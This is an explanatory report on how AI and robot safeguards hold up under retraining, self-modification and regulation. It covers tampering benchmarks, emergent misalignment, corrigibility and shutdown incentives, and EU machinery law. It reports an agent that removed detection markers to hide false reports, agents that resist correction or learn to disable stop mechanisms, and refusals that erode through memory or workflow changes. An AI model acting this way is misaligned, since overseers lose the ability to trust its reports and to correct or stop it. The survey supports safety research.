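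These figures are worst cases, which assume an attacker who has the weights, can run dozens of trials and can choose the best. They also depend on the grader. Using a different grading model lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score under malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.76. The test measures only written answers, not a robot's physical actions.

### Training against simulated tampering

TAR is one method for protecting a model's refusals against retraining. The developer repeatedly retrains a trial copy of the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the original so that later copies keep their safeguards.

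Hossain and colleagues tested the defended model that TAR's inventors had published. Its worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, and a more lenient grader gave it 24%. When they applied TAR to three models themselves, it lowered the average score under malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two.

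Whether such a defence looks successful depends largely on how strong the attack is. When Qwen3-8B was protected by a defence called Booster with default settings, a deliberately weak attack brought the model's score to 0.56, but only to 0.07 after the researchers tuned Booster against that attack. Under the full-strength attack, every version of Booster and TAR they tried in this experiment scored at least 0.82. They cite a review in which developers often reported that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while other teams found that the best lasted several hundred.

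### Disrupting harmful representations

Circuit breaking interferes with the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that it computes between reading a text and answering. Let a be this activity when the original model reads a harmful passage, and b the activity after the defensive training. The training pushes

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

towards zero. The new activity is then at right angles to the old and should carry little of the information the model would need for a harmful answer. For harmless text, the training keeps the activity close to what it was.

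TamperBench tested circuit breaking and four other defences, using models published by the defences' inventors, and found that tampering could defeat all five. An extension of circuit breaking called CRL helped a little against accidents, with an average of 0.26 after harmless retraining instead of 0.35, but made no difference under malicious tampering. Samuel Simko and Zhijing Jin worked on both TamperBench and CRL, so bias against CRL is an unlikely explanation. O'Brien and colleagues found circuit breaking fragile even without an attacker. The protection quickly wore off when they trained protected models on ordinary encyclopaedia text.

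### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model cannot easily recover knowledge it never had. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data and trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their stronger filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the main training set. The weaker version used the same filter for the main training, but in the final phase a small classifier then checked the flagged documents and kept many harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

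The researchers measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, using biology questions that are related to weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. When the questions offered no answers to choose from, the filtered models did no better than chance, yet they showed no apparent loss of general ability. The researchers tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models still resisted, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier defences, and training on ordinary text did not weaken their resistance at all.

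Retraining is still a modest amount of work for a determined attacker. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that a few thousand more steps would cost little. They expect an attacker to have more trouble obtaining the training material, since the harmless substitute they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to create.

Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered well when given a research abstract that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining combined with supplied information. A robot that can search the web could find such information itself.

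A more basic difficulty for robots is that filtering seems to work for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as insulting people or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that a team led by Pratyush Maini had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to retrain than models trained on unfiltered data. Concordia AI and Z.AI nevertheless cite Maini's work as evidence that filtering makes models more resistant to retraining.

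Most limits on a robot's behaviour concern how it uses common knowledge. A kitchen robot has to know what a knife is and where people are standing, and it could use the same knowledge to stab someone. No filter could remove its ability to harm without also removing its ability to help.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Besides removing refusals, retraining can cause harmful behavior in areas the new training data doesn't cover. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on examples of insecure computer code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

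*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a replication of the insecure-code experiment with 6,000 coding requests. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 questions per subject. Every set caused significant misbehaviour, and the wrong advice caused more than the insecure code. Subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones, a concern for companies that train models on records nobody has checked carefully.

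Domingues and colleagues repeated such experiments on eight models with published weights, using 13 sets of training data. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out test questions on the subject of the training. If r is the share of answers that showed a given misbehaviour before training and r′ the share afterwards, then

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

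A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer shows the misbehaviour after training. For example, a model that gave deceptive answers 60% of the time before training and 77% afterwards would have a shift of about 0.43.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
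| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Models trained on the same questions with good answers hardly shifted, so the bad answers caused the misbehaviour. Model size made no clear difference. Part of Ministral's high figure may reflect its loss of ability, because a less capable model makes more mistakes of every kind. Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero figure may be due to its design, since LoRA modified fewer of its parts. The researchers trained each model only once on each set, so they could not tell how much the results would vary between runs.

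Averaged over their eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight standard questions, although discrimination shifted by 0.18. Emergent misalignment thus depends heavily on the model, the training method and the questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Controlling for answer length also removed most of the rapid recovery that earlier work had reported when affected models were given a little further training.

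The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but a company that retrains a model on one subject has good reason to test it on others. For example, a robot maker that trained a planner on badly written repair manuals could miss damage to the planner's behavior on other tasks if it tested only repairs.

### Released and hosted weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. According to Concordia AI and Z.AI, the developer also can't see how people use the model, stop those who misuse it or install a correction on their copies. Any defence has to be in the weights before release. Z.AI first had security partners test its own model, GLM-5.3, under controlled conditions, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations. This let Z.AI look for problems while it could still fix them, but it could not prevent later tampering.

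If the weights stay on a provider's servers, customers can still have the model retrained, but the provider runs the training. The provider can inspect the training examples, add refusals to them, test the new version and decline to offer it if it has lost too many safeguards. The 3/n rule gives the number of harmful requests such a test needs. The provider can also restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

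Concordia AI and Z.AI note that customers' retraining can override safeguards even on hosted models. Hossain and colleagues describe research in which harmful training data passed the provider's checks because it looked harmless. A provider that inspects only the training data may therefore miss the problem, which makes testing the retrained model more important. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend new tests after any material change to a model's training data, training method, design or tools.

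A robot may lose its connection to a distant server or need an answer within milliseconds, so its maker may store the model's weights on the robot without publishing them. Most people can't get the weights this way, but an intruder who takes over the robot's computer might copy or replace them. The maker could instead have a hosted model plan the tasks and use a neural network on the robot only to control its movements, but the robot would then need a safe way to stop if it no longer received plans.

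### From written answers to movements

The findings on refusals apply most directly to robots that use a language model as a planner. If the planner no longer refuses harmful requests, it may turn a request to hurt someone into a list of steps, and the control software will carry them out unless a separate monitor intervenes. The plan can still fail because the robot is too weak or clumsy, and StrongREJECT would give a convincing plan a high score even if no robot could follow it.

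Vision-language-action models need different tests, since many of their dangerous actions follow from innocent instructions. "Close the drawer" is harmful only if someone's hand is in the drawer, so a model could refuse every violent request and still injure people by following ordinary ones. TamperBench, the emergent misalignment experiments and *Deep Ignorance* all measured text, so none of them shows how often retraining would cause such accidents.

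The obstacle experiments by Huang, Chang and colleagues show that retraining can change a robot's physical safety. Training on more varied paths led π0.5 to avoid familiar obstacles in most runs even without a filter, although nobody had given it a rule about obstacles. Later training on demonstrations with a clear path might make it worse at avoiding obstacles again, but the experiments did not test this.

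A physical counterpart to TamperBench could put a retrained robot through staged scenes with dummies, measure how hard it hits them, and require it to keep 90% of its original success at ordinary tasks. The test would need many runs, because a robot that hits a dummy in 5% of runs has about a 36% chance of completing 20 runs without a collision.

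## Agents that modify themselves

In the retraining experiments, people chose the new examples. An agent can also change itself while it works, perhaps without anyone reviewing the change or even knowing about it.

### Forms of self-modification

The mildest form of self-modification is learning from new data by a fixed rule. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a new sofa will take a different route afterwards, but its makers decided how each observation would affect the route. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) does not count ordinary learning algorithms as self-modification, because a single unchanging rule still determines the agent's next action from everything it has experienced.

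An agent based on a language model can also write notes to a memory and read them before later tasks. It can make tools, which are small programs that it saves and reuses. The most far-reaching change an agent can make is to rewrite the code that selects its actions, or the goal that this code is meant to achieve.

Agents that people could install in 2026 were already writing to memory and making tools. *EvoClawBench* (2026) tested how well two of them, OpenClaw and nanobot, wrote "skills" (reusable procedures) from their own earlier runs. They did not do so reliably, and the skills sometimes fitted the earlier run too closely to help when the agent repeated the same task.

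Developers still make most changes to a model's weights, by retraining the model and releasing a new version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Agents that rewrite their own code are mainly research systems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while repairing software, and Gödel Agent, which alters its own program as it runs. No robot maker appears to sell a machine that rewrites its control program or its goals.

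### Why an agent might protect its goal

In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently intelligent agent would try to keep its goal, even if nobody told it to. If a chess program's only goal is to win, and it can predict that it would win less often with a different goal, then its current goal gives it a reason not to change.

Everitt and colleagues put the argument into mathematics and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, a utility function gives each time step a score between 0 and 1, and later scores count for less:

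total = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, an agent that scores 1 at every step has a total of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

One of their examples is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that awards 1 at every step, whatever happens. Suppose the program would average 0.8 per step over ten steps if it kept its present goal, for a total of 8. If it switched, it would score the full 10 by the new goal, but it would play carelessly and average only 0.1 per step by the present goal, for a total of 1.

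| Kind of agent | How it judges the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whichever goal it will then hold | 8 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that its behaviour will not change | 8 | 8 | May do either |
| Realistic | By its present goal, with its changed behaviour taken into account | 8 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

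Everitt and colleagues proved a general result for each row. A hedonistic agent can always reach the highest possible value by adopting a goal that anything satisfies. It may then care only about surviving to keep receiving its scores. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with the best possible strategy will make only changes that leave its actions just as good by its original goal.

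The proof assumes an agent that always finds the best option and knows exactly what each modification will do. Real agents make mistakes, which can accumulate. If each rewrite left an agent pursuing its original goal 99% as well as before, after 100 rewrites it would pursue that goal only about 37% as well as it did at the start. Agents based on language models also have no explicit utility function, so the theorem describes an ideal and does not predict what they will do.

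According to the theorem, a perfect realistic agent will not alter its goal, but it could still cheat by altering the information that the goal depends on, for example by making the chessboard program report a win. Everitt and colleagues also note that such an agent may remove its own habit of exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the expected score.

Keeping the goal fixed is also a problem if the designers intended the agent to learn what people want. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* describes a delivery drone that does not know whether its customer is at home or at work, but can find out by giving up a small fraction of a point. The drone's present goal gives half a point for a delivery to either place, so checking would only lower its score. The philosopher Daniel Dewey proposed a different rule in 2011, under which the agent scores each possible future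 by the goals it would consider likely after learning what that future reveals. Under this rule, the drone expects a full point, minus the small deduction, if it checks, so it does.

### Hooker's ethical machine

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018), John Hooker of Carnegie Mellon University argues that a machine with the right kind of autonomy would have a moral reason not to tamper with its ethics. He counts behaviour as autonomous action only if the agent has coherent reasons that explain it. Reasons that justify an action for one agent must also justify it for every other agent to whom they apply. Someone who lies whenever it is convenient would therefore have to accept that everyone may do so, but then nobody would believe the lies and they would achieve nothing. Hooker concludes that unethical behaviour is incoherent and so is not really action. A truly autonomous machine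 is thus an ethical one, and it "will not reprogram itself to circumvent ethics, because this is unethical."

The conclusion follows largely from the definition. If a machine did remove its ethical rules, Hooker could say that it had not been truly autonomous. This doesn't help an engineer who has to decide whether a particular machine will keep its rules.

The argument also requires the machine's ethics to be correct. Hooker discusses the objection that a robot with Kant's ethics might refuse to lie even to protect a refugee, and replies that a better formulation of the principle permits the lie. But a robot built with the strict version would regard the better one as permission to do wrong. It would then resist the correction out of loyalty to ethics, much as a realistic agent protects whatever goal it has.

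Correct principles are not enough if the designers implement them badly. A robot might refuse to harm people but fail to recognise someone under a blanket as a person. It could then delete a safety check that seemed to serve no purpose, without intending to escape its ethical constraints.

Hooker accepts that any ethical theory has bugs, which engineers should find and remove through updates, and that machines need safeguards against malfunction. He also expects an autonomous robot to consent to repair, because a defective robot cannot carry out its duties. Relying on this consent works well for a rusty joint, which the robot can recognise as a defect. But if the defect is in the robot's ethical judgement, that faulty judgement would help decide whether the robot needs repair.

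*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* describes a more restrictive approach, in which designers choose an ethical theory before they build the system and do not let that theory change during use. They can then verify the system in advance, including any settings it is allowed to learn. This restriction keeps the agent from rewriting its ethics, but any error the designers missed will remain until someone corrects it.

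### The conflict with correction

Suppose the chess program's designers notice that they gave it the wrong goal and want to install another. Under the present goal, continuing unchanged is worth 8 and accepting the new goal is worth 1. A realistic agent would therefore prevent the installation if doing so lowered its score by less than 7. It would resist an authorised technician just as it would an intruder, since both would lower its score. Clarke worried that people might be unable to revise a robot's outdated values, and that worry is stronger here because the robot has a reason to prevent the revision.

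*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an AI system as corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. The paper studies an agent with a shutdown button, which looks like an easy case. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but it should neither prevent people from pressing it nor cause them to. Any subsystem it creates, and any modified version of itself, should behave the same way.

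To see why this is difficult, suppose the agent expects a score of 8 if it continues its work, and the designers award it a score of s for shutting down after the button is pressed. If s is 5, the agent gains 3 by blocking the button. If s is 10, it gains 2 by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. Only s = 8 removes both incentives, and the right value changes whenever the agent's expected score for continuing changes.

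In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone sitting in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI could defeat this arrangement by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed correcting the AI's utility function to compensate it for whatever it would lose, so that it has nothing to gain from interfering.

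An agent that is indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed has nothing to gain from keeping the button working. A robot might remove the button's radio receiver to save the little power it uses. It could also build a helper without a button, which Clarke's procreation law was meant to prevent. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore adds the condition that the agent must want to preserve the button and its effects even if it can modify itself. Soares and colleagues found that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements, and described the problem as "wide-open".

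One later reply is to make shutdown the agent's final goal. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, argues that such an agent would switch itself off instead of hurting people if it escaped human control. Its shutdown would also warn its developers that it had acquired a dangerous ability. To get useful work from it, they would have to withhold the off switch until it finished a task. Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection, that such an agent has an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein considers this problem less serious than it seems. For a robot, how serious the problem is depends largely on what would lead operators to shut it down. If they reliably did so when it dropped a tray of glasses, it would have an incentive to drop trays.

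An emergency stop that cuts power to the motors works whatever the robot's goal is, as long as the robot cannot reach the circuit or keep people away from the button. This is a good reason to put the stop outside the agent's control. Doing so does not fully solve the problem, because *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that agents can learn to disable the mechanism meant to stop them.

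### Rice's theorem

Instead of shaping the agent's incentives, designers could check every change before it takes effect. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what such a check can do. The theorem covers any property of what programs do, rather than how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. No general procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of this kind.

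No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever command a robot to exceed its speed limit. Suppose such a checker existed. Take any program P and write a new one that runs P with no connection to the motors and then commands an excessive speed. The new program breaks the limit exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell us whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

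The theorem concerns a checker that must give the right answer for every program, but an engineer can often still prove something about a particular one. If the last line of a program replaces every speed above 0.5 metres per second with 0.5, and nothing else can command the motors, the engineer can easily prove that the commanded speed never exceeds 0.5. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with finite memory has a finite number of states, so in principle a checker could examine them all, although this is practical only for very small programs.

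A checker can also avoid the problem by accepting a change only if it comes with a proof of safety. It will then reject some safe changes because nobody has found a proof. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but a small program can check a finished one mechanically. An agent could thus write both the new code and the proof, while a checker that it cannot modify decides whether to install the code.

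The best-known design for a self-modifying agent is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that for years no one could build a feasible version.

Proving that a change is beneficial is much harder than proving that it leaves a speed limit in force. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool ought to help, but it may confuse the agent's language model, and nobody can derive the outcome from the code. A Gödel machine would also measure benefit by its own utility function, so if its designers had specified the wrong function, the requirement for proof would preserve that mistake.

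### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced proofs with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent studies records of its failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The underlying language model and the procedure for choosing agents do not change.

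After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems it was given from SWE-bench, a test based on real software repairs, up from 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were practical, such as editing a few lines of a file instead of replacing the whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best. These improvements also helped when the researchers switched to other language models. The researchers ran every agent in an isolated environment with time limits, and they found no sign of malicious behaviour.

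In a separate experiment, one agent did defeat a check for false reports. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run a test when it had not, and the researchers asked the system to reduce these reports. To detect them, they had the agent's code add special markers whenever it really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating tool use. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through real improvements. Another scored the full 2 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had removed the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector found nothing.

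Zhang, Hu and colleagues had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they left the functions visible. The agent had changed the evidence that the scoring formula used, but not the formula or the goal, and Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out. A robot that improved its collision record by disconnecting its collision sensor would be doing the same thing.

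### Losing safeguards without an attacker

Agents can also lose their limits while trying to get better at legitimate work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this for changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order and combination of its steps).

In the memory experiment, a coding agent solved software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies that had worked. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before it had any notes to 54.4% with them, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights did not change, so checking their hash would not have detected the change in behavior.

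A single event can be enough to make an agent's behavior unsafe. In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its rate of unsafe decisions had risen sharply. The researchers also gave seven leading models invented records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Several of the models then chose what had earned good ratings over what the person needed in more than 60% of tests, although none had done so without the records. In one case, a medical agent told a patient who had been shot to breathe deeply. Because the researchers wrote the records to make a harmful shortcut look successful, the percentages do not measure how often ordinary work would produce such a record.

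Changing the workflow also made the agent less safe. An automatic search for better performance on programming tasks chose a harmless-looking workflow that generated three answers and combined them. The share of harmful requests the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the combining step favored detailed answers, and a harmful program is more detailed than a refusal.

When agents made a tool for one task and reused it where security mattered, they acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases across eight models, with 25 test cases each. Another language model judged the results. Agents were worse at inspecting other people's tools. When given software with hidden malicious code, the best of six models refused to adopt it only 7.28% of the time.

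Simple warnings and extra safety training reduced unsafe behavior but did not eliminate it. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original 99.4%. Asking agents to assess a tool's safety before adopting it raised the best model's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69%. For a model that had trained itself on problems it invented, extra safety training raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

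Sudden changes like the refund agent's may be easier to notice than slow ones. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring gradual drift by comparing the meaning, wording and structure of an agent's successive outputs. It found that gains from early cycles of self-improvement came with little loss of alignment (how well the system keeps to its intended goals and limits), while later gains came with a greater loss.

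### When a correct repair goes unused

A system may keep running an unsafe version of itself even after it has produced a safe one. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that must check that they have permission before they act. Language models repeatedly rewrote the agents' code to make it more efficient. One common change was to store an earlier permission and reuse it until a version number changed.

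This passed every test at first. The researchers then changed the rules to let someone elsewhere withdraw a permission without changing the version number. After that change, 22 of the 24 agents improved by GPT-5.6 Sol acted without permission. The original, slower program still worked because it checked permissions every time. A warehouse robot could fail the same way if its copy of the map showed an aisle as open to robots and a new system let supervisors close the aisle without updating that copy.

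The researchers next ran 48 longer histories using parts of existing self-improvement systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of these, the system kept selecting an unsafe program although its archive contained a correct one, because it ranked programs by their old test scores and the unsafe programs had scored very well under the old rules. When the researchers had the system recalculate the scores under the new rules, all 48 histories ended with programs that passed the original set of tests. On separate tests that combined events in new ways, 43 of the 48 programs were fully correct, and three still acted without permission.

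Another cause was the rule of keeping the current program if every proposed replacement fails. This can leave an unsafe program running, though many engineers would consider the rule cautious. In 14 cases where the current program and both replacements failed, returning to the original program was always safe and keeping the current one never was. Starting repairs from the original also helped. Of 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of editing the failed code, compared with one when the edits started from the original.

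Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend testing each program under current rules before it runs. If it fails, the agent should fall back to an older program that passes those tests, or pause if none does. In their main experiment, agents under such controls ended fully correct and cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of testing. But the agents started with a correct program and reliable tests written by people, and they could not edit the tests or the rule for choosing programs.

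That last condition may not hold for newer designs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Such an agent could remove the retesting step because it was slow. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest exploring a component that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

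## Laws and standards on changing a machine after sale

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety rules for machines sold or first used in the EU. From 20 January 2027, it is due to require that people can correct a self-learning robot at all times to keep it safe. Manufacturers will have to meet this requirement even though researchers do not yet know how to guarantee it for an agent capable enough to resist correction.

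Several other European laws can apply to the same robot. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products that contain software, the AI Act covers risky uses of artificial intelligence, and the new Product Liability Directive determines who compensates injured people. In December 2026 many of these rules had not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Starting date |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting of attacks | 11 September 2026 |
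| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The Machinery Regulation excludes road vehicles, most household appliances, and machines specially built for armed forces or police. It therefore covers a factory arm but not a driverless car or a typical robot vacuum cleaner.

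### Who may change a machine

European law allows people other than the manufacturer to change a machine. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine and must declare, on their own responsibility, that it meets the requirements. People who modify their own machines for private, non-professional use are exempt. Importers and distributors face a stricter test, because they count as manufacturers if they change a product in a way that "might" affect its compliance.

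The regulation also bars operators and the machine itself from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A self-learning machine must also stay within its defined task and space. An agent that deleted a safety check to work faster would violate these requirements, and the manufacturer would be responsible for making that possible.

Manufacturers must identify the software and data that a machine needs to meet the safety requirements, and protect them "adequately" against accidental or intentional corruption. Where the risks call for it, control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks. The default password on MiR's safety computers would be hard to justify under these rules.

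"Adequately" is open to interpretation, and manufacturers asked for more time. In January 2026, the farm machinery association CEMA published a joint industry paper, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026). The machine tool association CECIMO wrote in its *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) that a delay was needed because the requirements were unclear and the standards explaining how to meet them were not expected until late 2026. Industry wanted these provisions to start together with the Cyber Resilience Act so that companies would not have to redesign their products twice. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed both this delay and a second request to postpone independent assessment of certain AI systems.

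The EU amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026 but granted neither request. The European Commission's guidance, which is not legally binding, has also been slow to appear. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an expert group approved the chapter on protection against corruption on 5 November 2026, eleven weeks before the rules were due to start.

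US law bars car manufacturers, dealers and repair businesses from knowingly disabling equipment that a federal safety standard requires, but the ban does not apply to owners working on their own cars. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, has no specific standard for factory robots and relies on general rules about dangerous machinery.

### When a machine needs a new assessment

Before selling a machine in the EU, its manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, which checks it against the legal safety requirements, and then attaches the CE mark. Under the previous law, users were often unsure whether an upgraded machine needed a new mark, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. The Machinery Regulation now defines a substantial modification, physical or digital, by three conditions that must all hold:

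1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
2. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
3. The change makes it necessary to add guards or protective devices that require alterations to the safety control system, or to take further measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever modified the machine must then assess it again. If the machine belongs to a larger production line, they do not have to repeat tests on parts the change does not affect.

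The first condition excludes most of the manufacturer's own updates. When manufacturers assess a machine's risks before sale, they must consider the software updates they foresee, but nobody has to approve each update. Universal Robots' update with the emergency-stop fault would probably not have counted as a substantial modification, because the company had planned the update. The company would still have had to correct the fault immediately and, since it endangered people, inform the authorities. For planned updates, the law therefore relies mainly on manufacturers testing their own updates and correcting faults afterwards.

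The AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk AI systems that keep learning after sale. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the first assessment. For example, a company could specify that a system will adjust to each customer's products, and within what limits. Changing the system's purpose would require a new assessment.

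The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the act's requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act articles it must reflect do not include the one containing the exception for learning systems. The words "foreseen or planned" in the Machinery Regulation may have much the same effect, but this will be unclear until the Commission writes the new requirements.

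The amended AI Act applies to most high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the starting date. A company might therefore postpone a safer design to keep an old product exempt.

### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of cars and medical devices go further and examine a company's plans for changes before it makes them.

United Nations Regulation 156, which the EU and Japan apply to road vehicles, requires an authority to inspect the manufacturer's system for managing updates and certify it for up to three years. The manufacturer must then judge whether each update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing the update. The vehicle must also check that updates are genuine, and return to its earlier software or a safe state if an over-the-air installation fails.

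The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve specific changes to a medical device in advance, a power Congress confirmed in December 2022. The company selling the device submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For instance, the maker of a program that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from more hospitals, and promise to release a new version only if it still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set. The plan would not cover a version that found only 94%, or a version for a different organ.

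The FDA's method gives stronger evidence about each change, because an outside reviewer has seen the test and the passing score in advance. It suits products whose makers can predict how the products will change. Regulation 156 works better for a car company that releases dozens of unrelated updates a year, but it depends on the company noticing which updates matter. A company that overlooks an interaction between programs, as Waymo did before its school bus recall, won't report it to an authority or include it in a plan's tests.

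Waymo did not need either kind of approval. In the United States, car manufacturers certify their own vehicles and release updates without the federal regulator's prior approval, though the regulator can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. This lets a company distribute repairs quickly, but any mistakes in an update can reach the public before the regulator reviews it.

### What a machine must record

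The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to keep that information easily accessible at all times. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.

| Record | How long |
|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software installed after sale | 5 years after installation |
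| Safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems in self-learning machines | 1 year after collection |
| The manufacturer's technical documents | At least 10 years after sale |

National authorities can ask for these records, and for the source code if they need it, to check that a machine meets the requirements.

Keeping the decision data for one year may not be long enough for a lawsuit. Under the Product Liability Directive, injured people generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Someone who sued after two years might find that the robot had already erased its record of why it moved. The regulation also provides for the intervention log and the decision data "exclusively" to show an authority that the machine complies. Courts can order companies to disclose relevant evidence under the directive, but it is unclear how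 they will treat data kept only to show compliance.

Another weakness is that the regulation requires evidence of an intervention but not the name of the person responsible. If every technician uses the same password, a log might record when someone changed a speed limit but not who did it.

### How long a manufacturer must repair it

A manufacturer that has reason to believe its machine does not comply with the Machinery Regulation must correct, withdraw or recall it immediately. This duty applies however old the machine is, but it concerns machines that did not comply and does not oblige manufacturers to improve old machines as new dangers appear.

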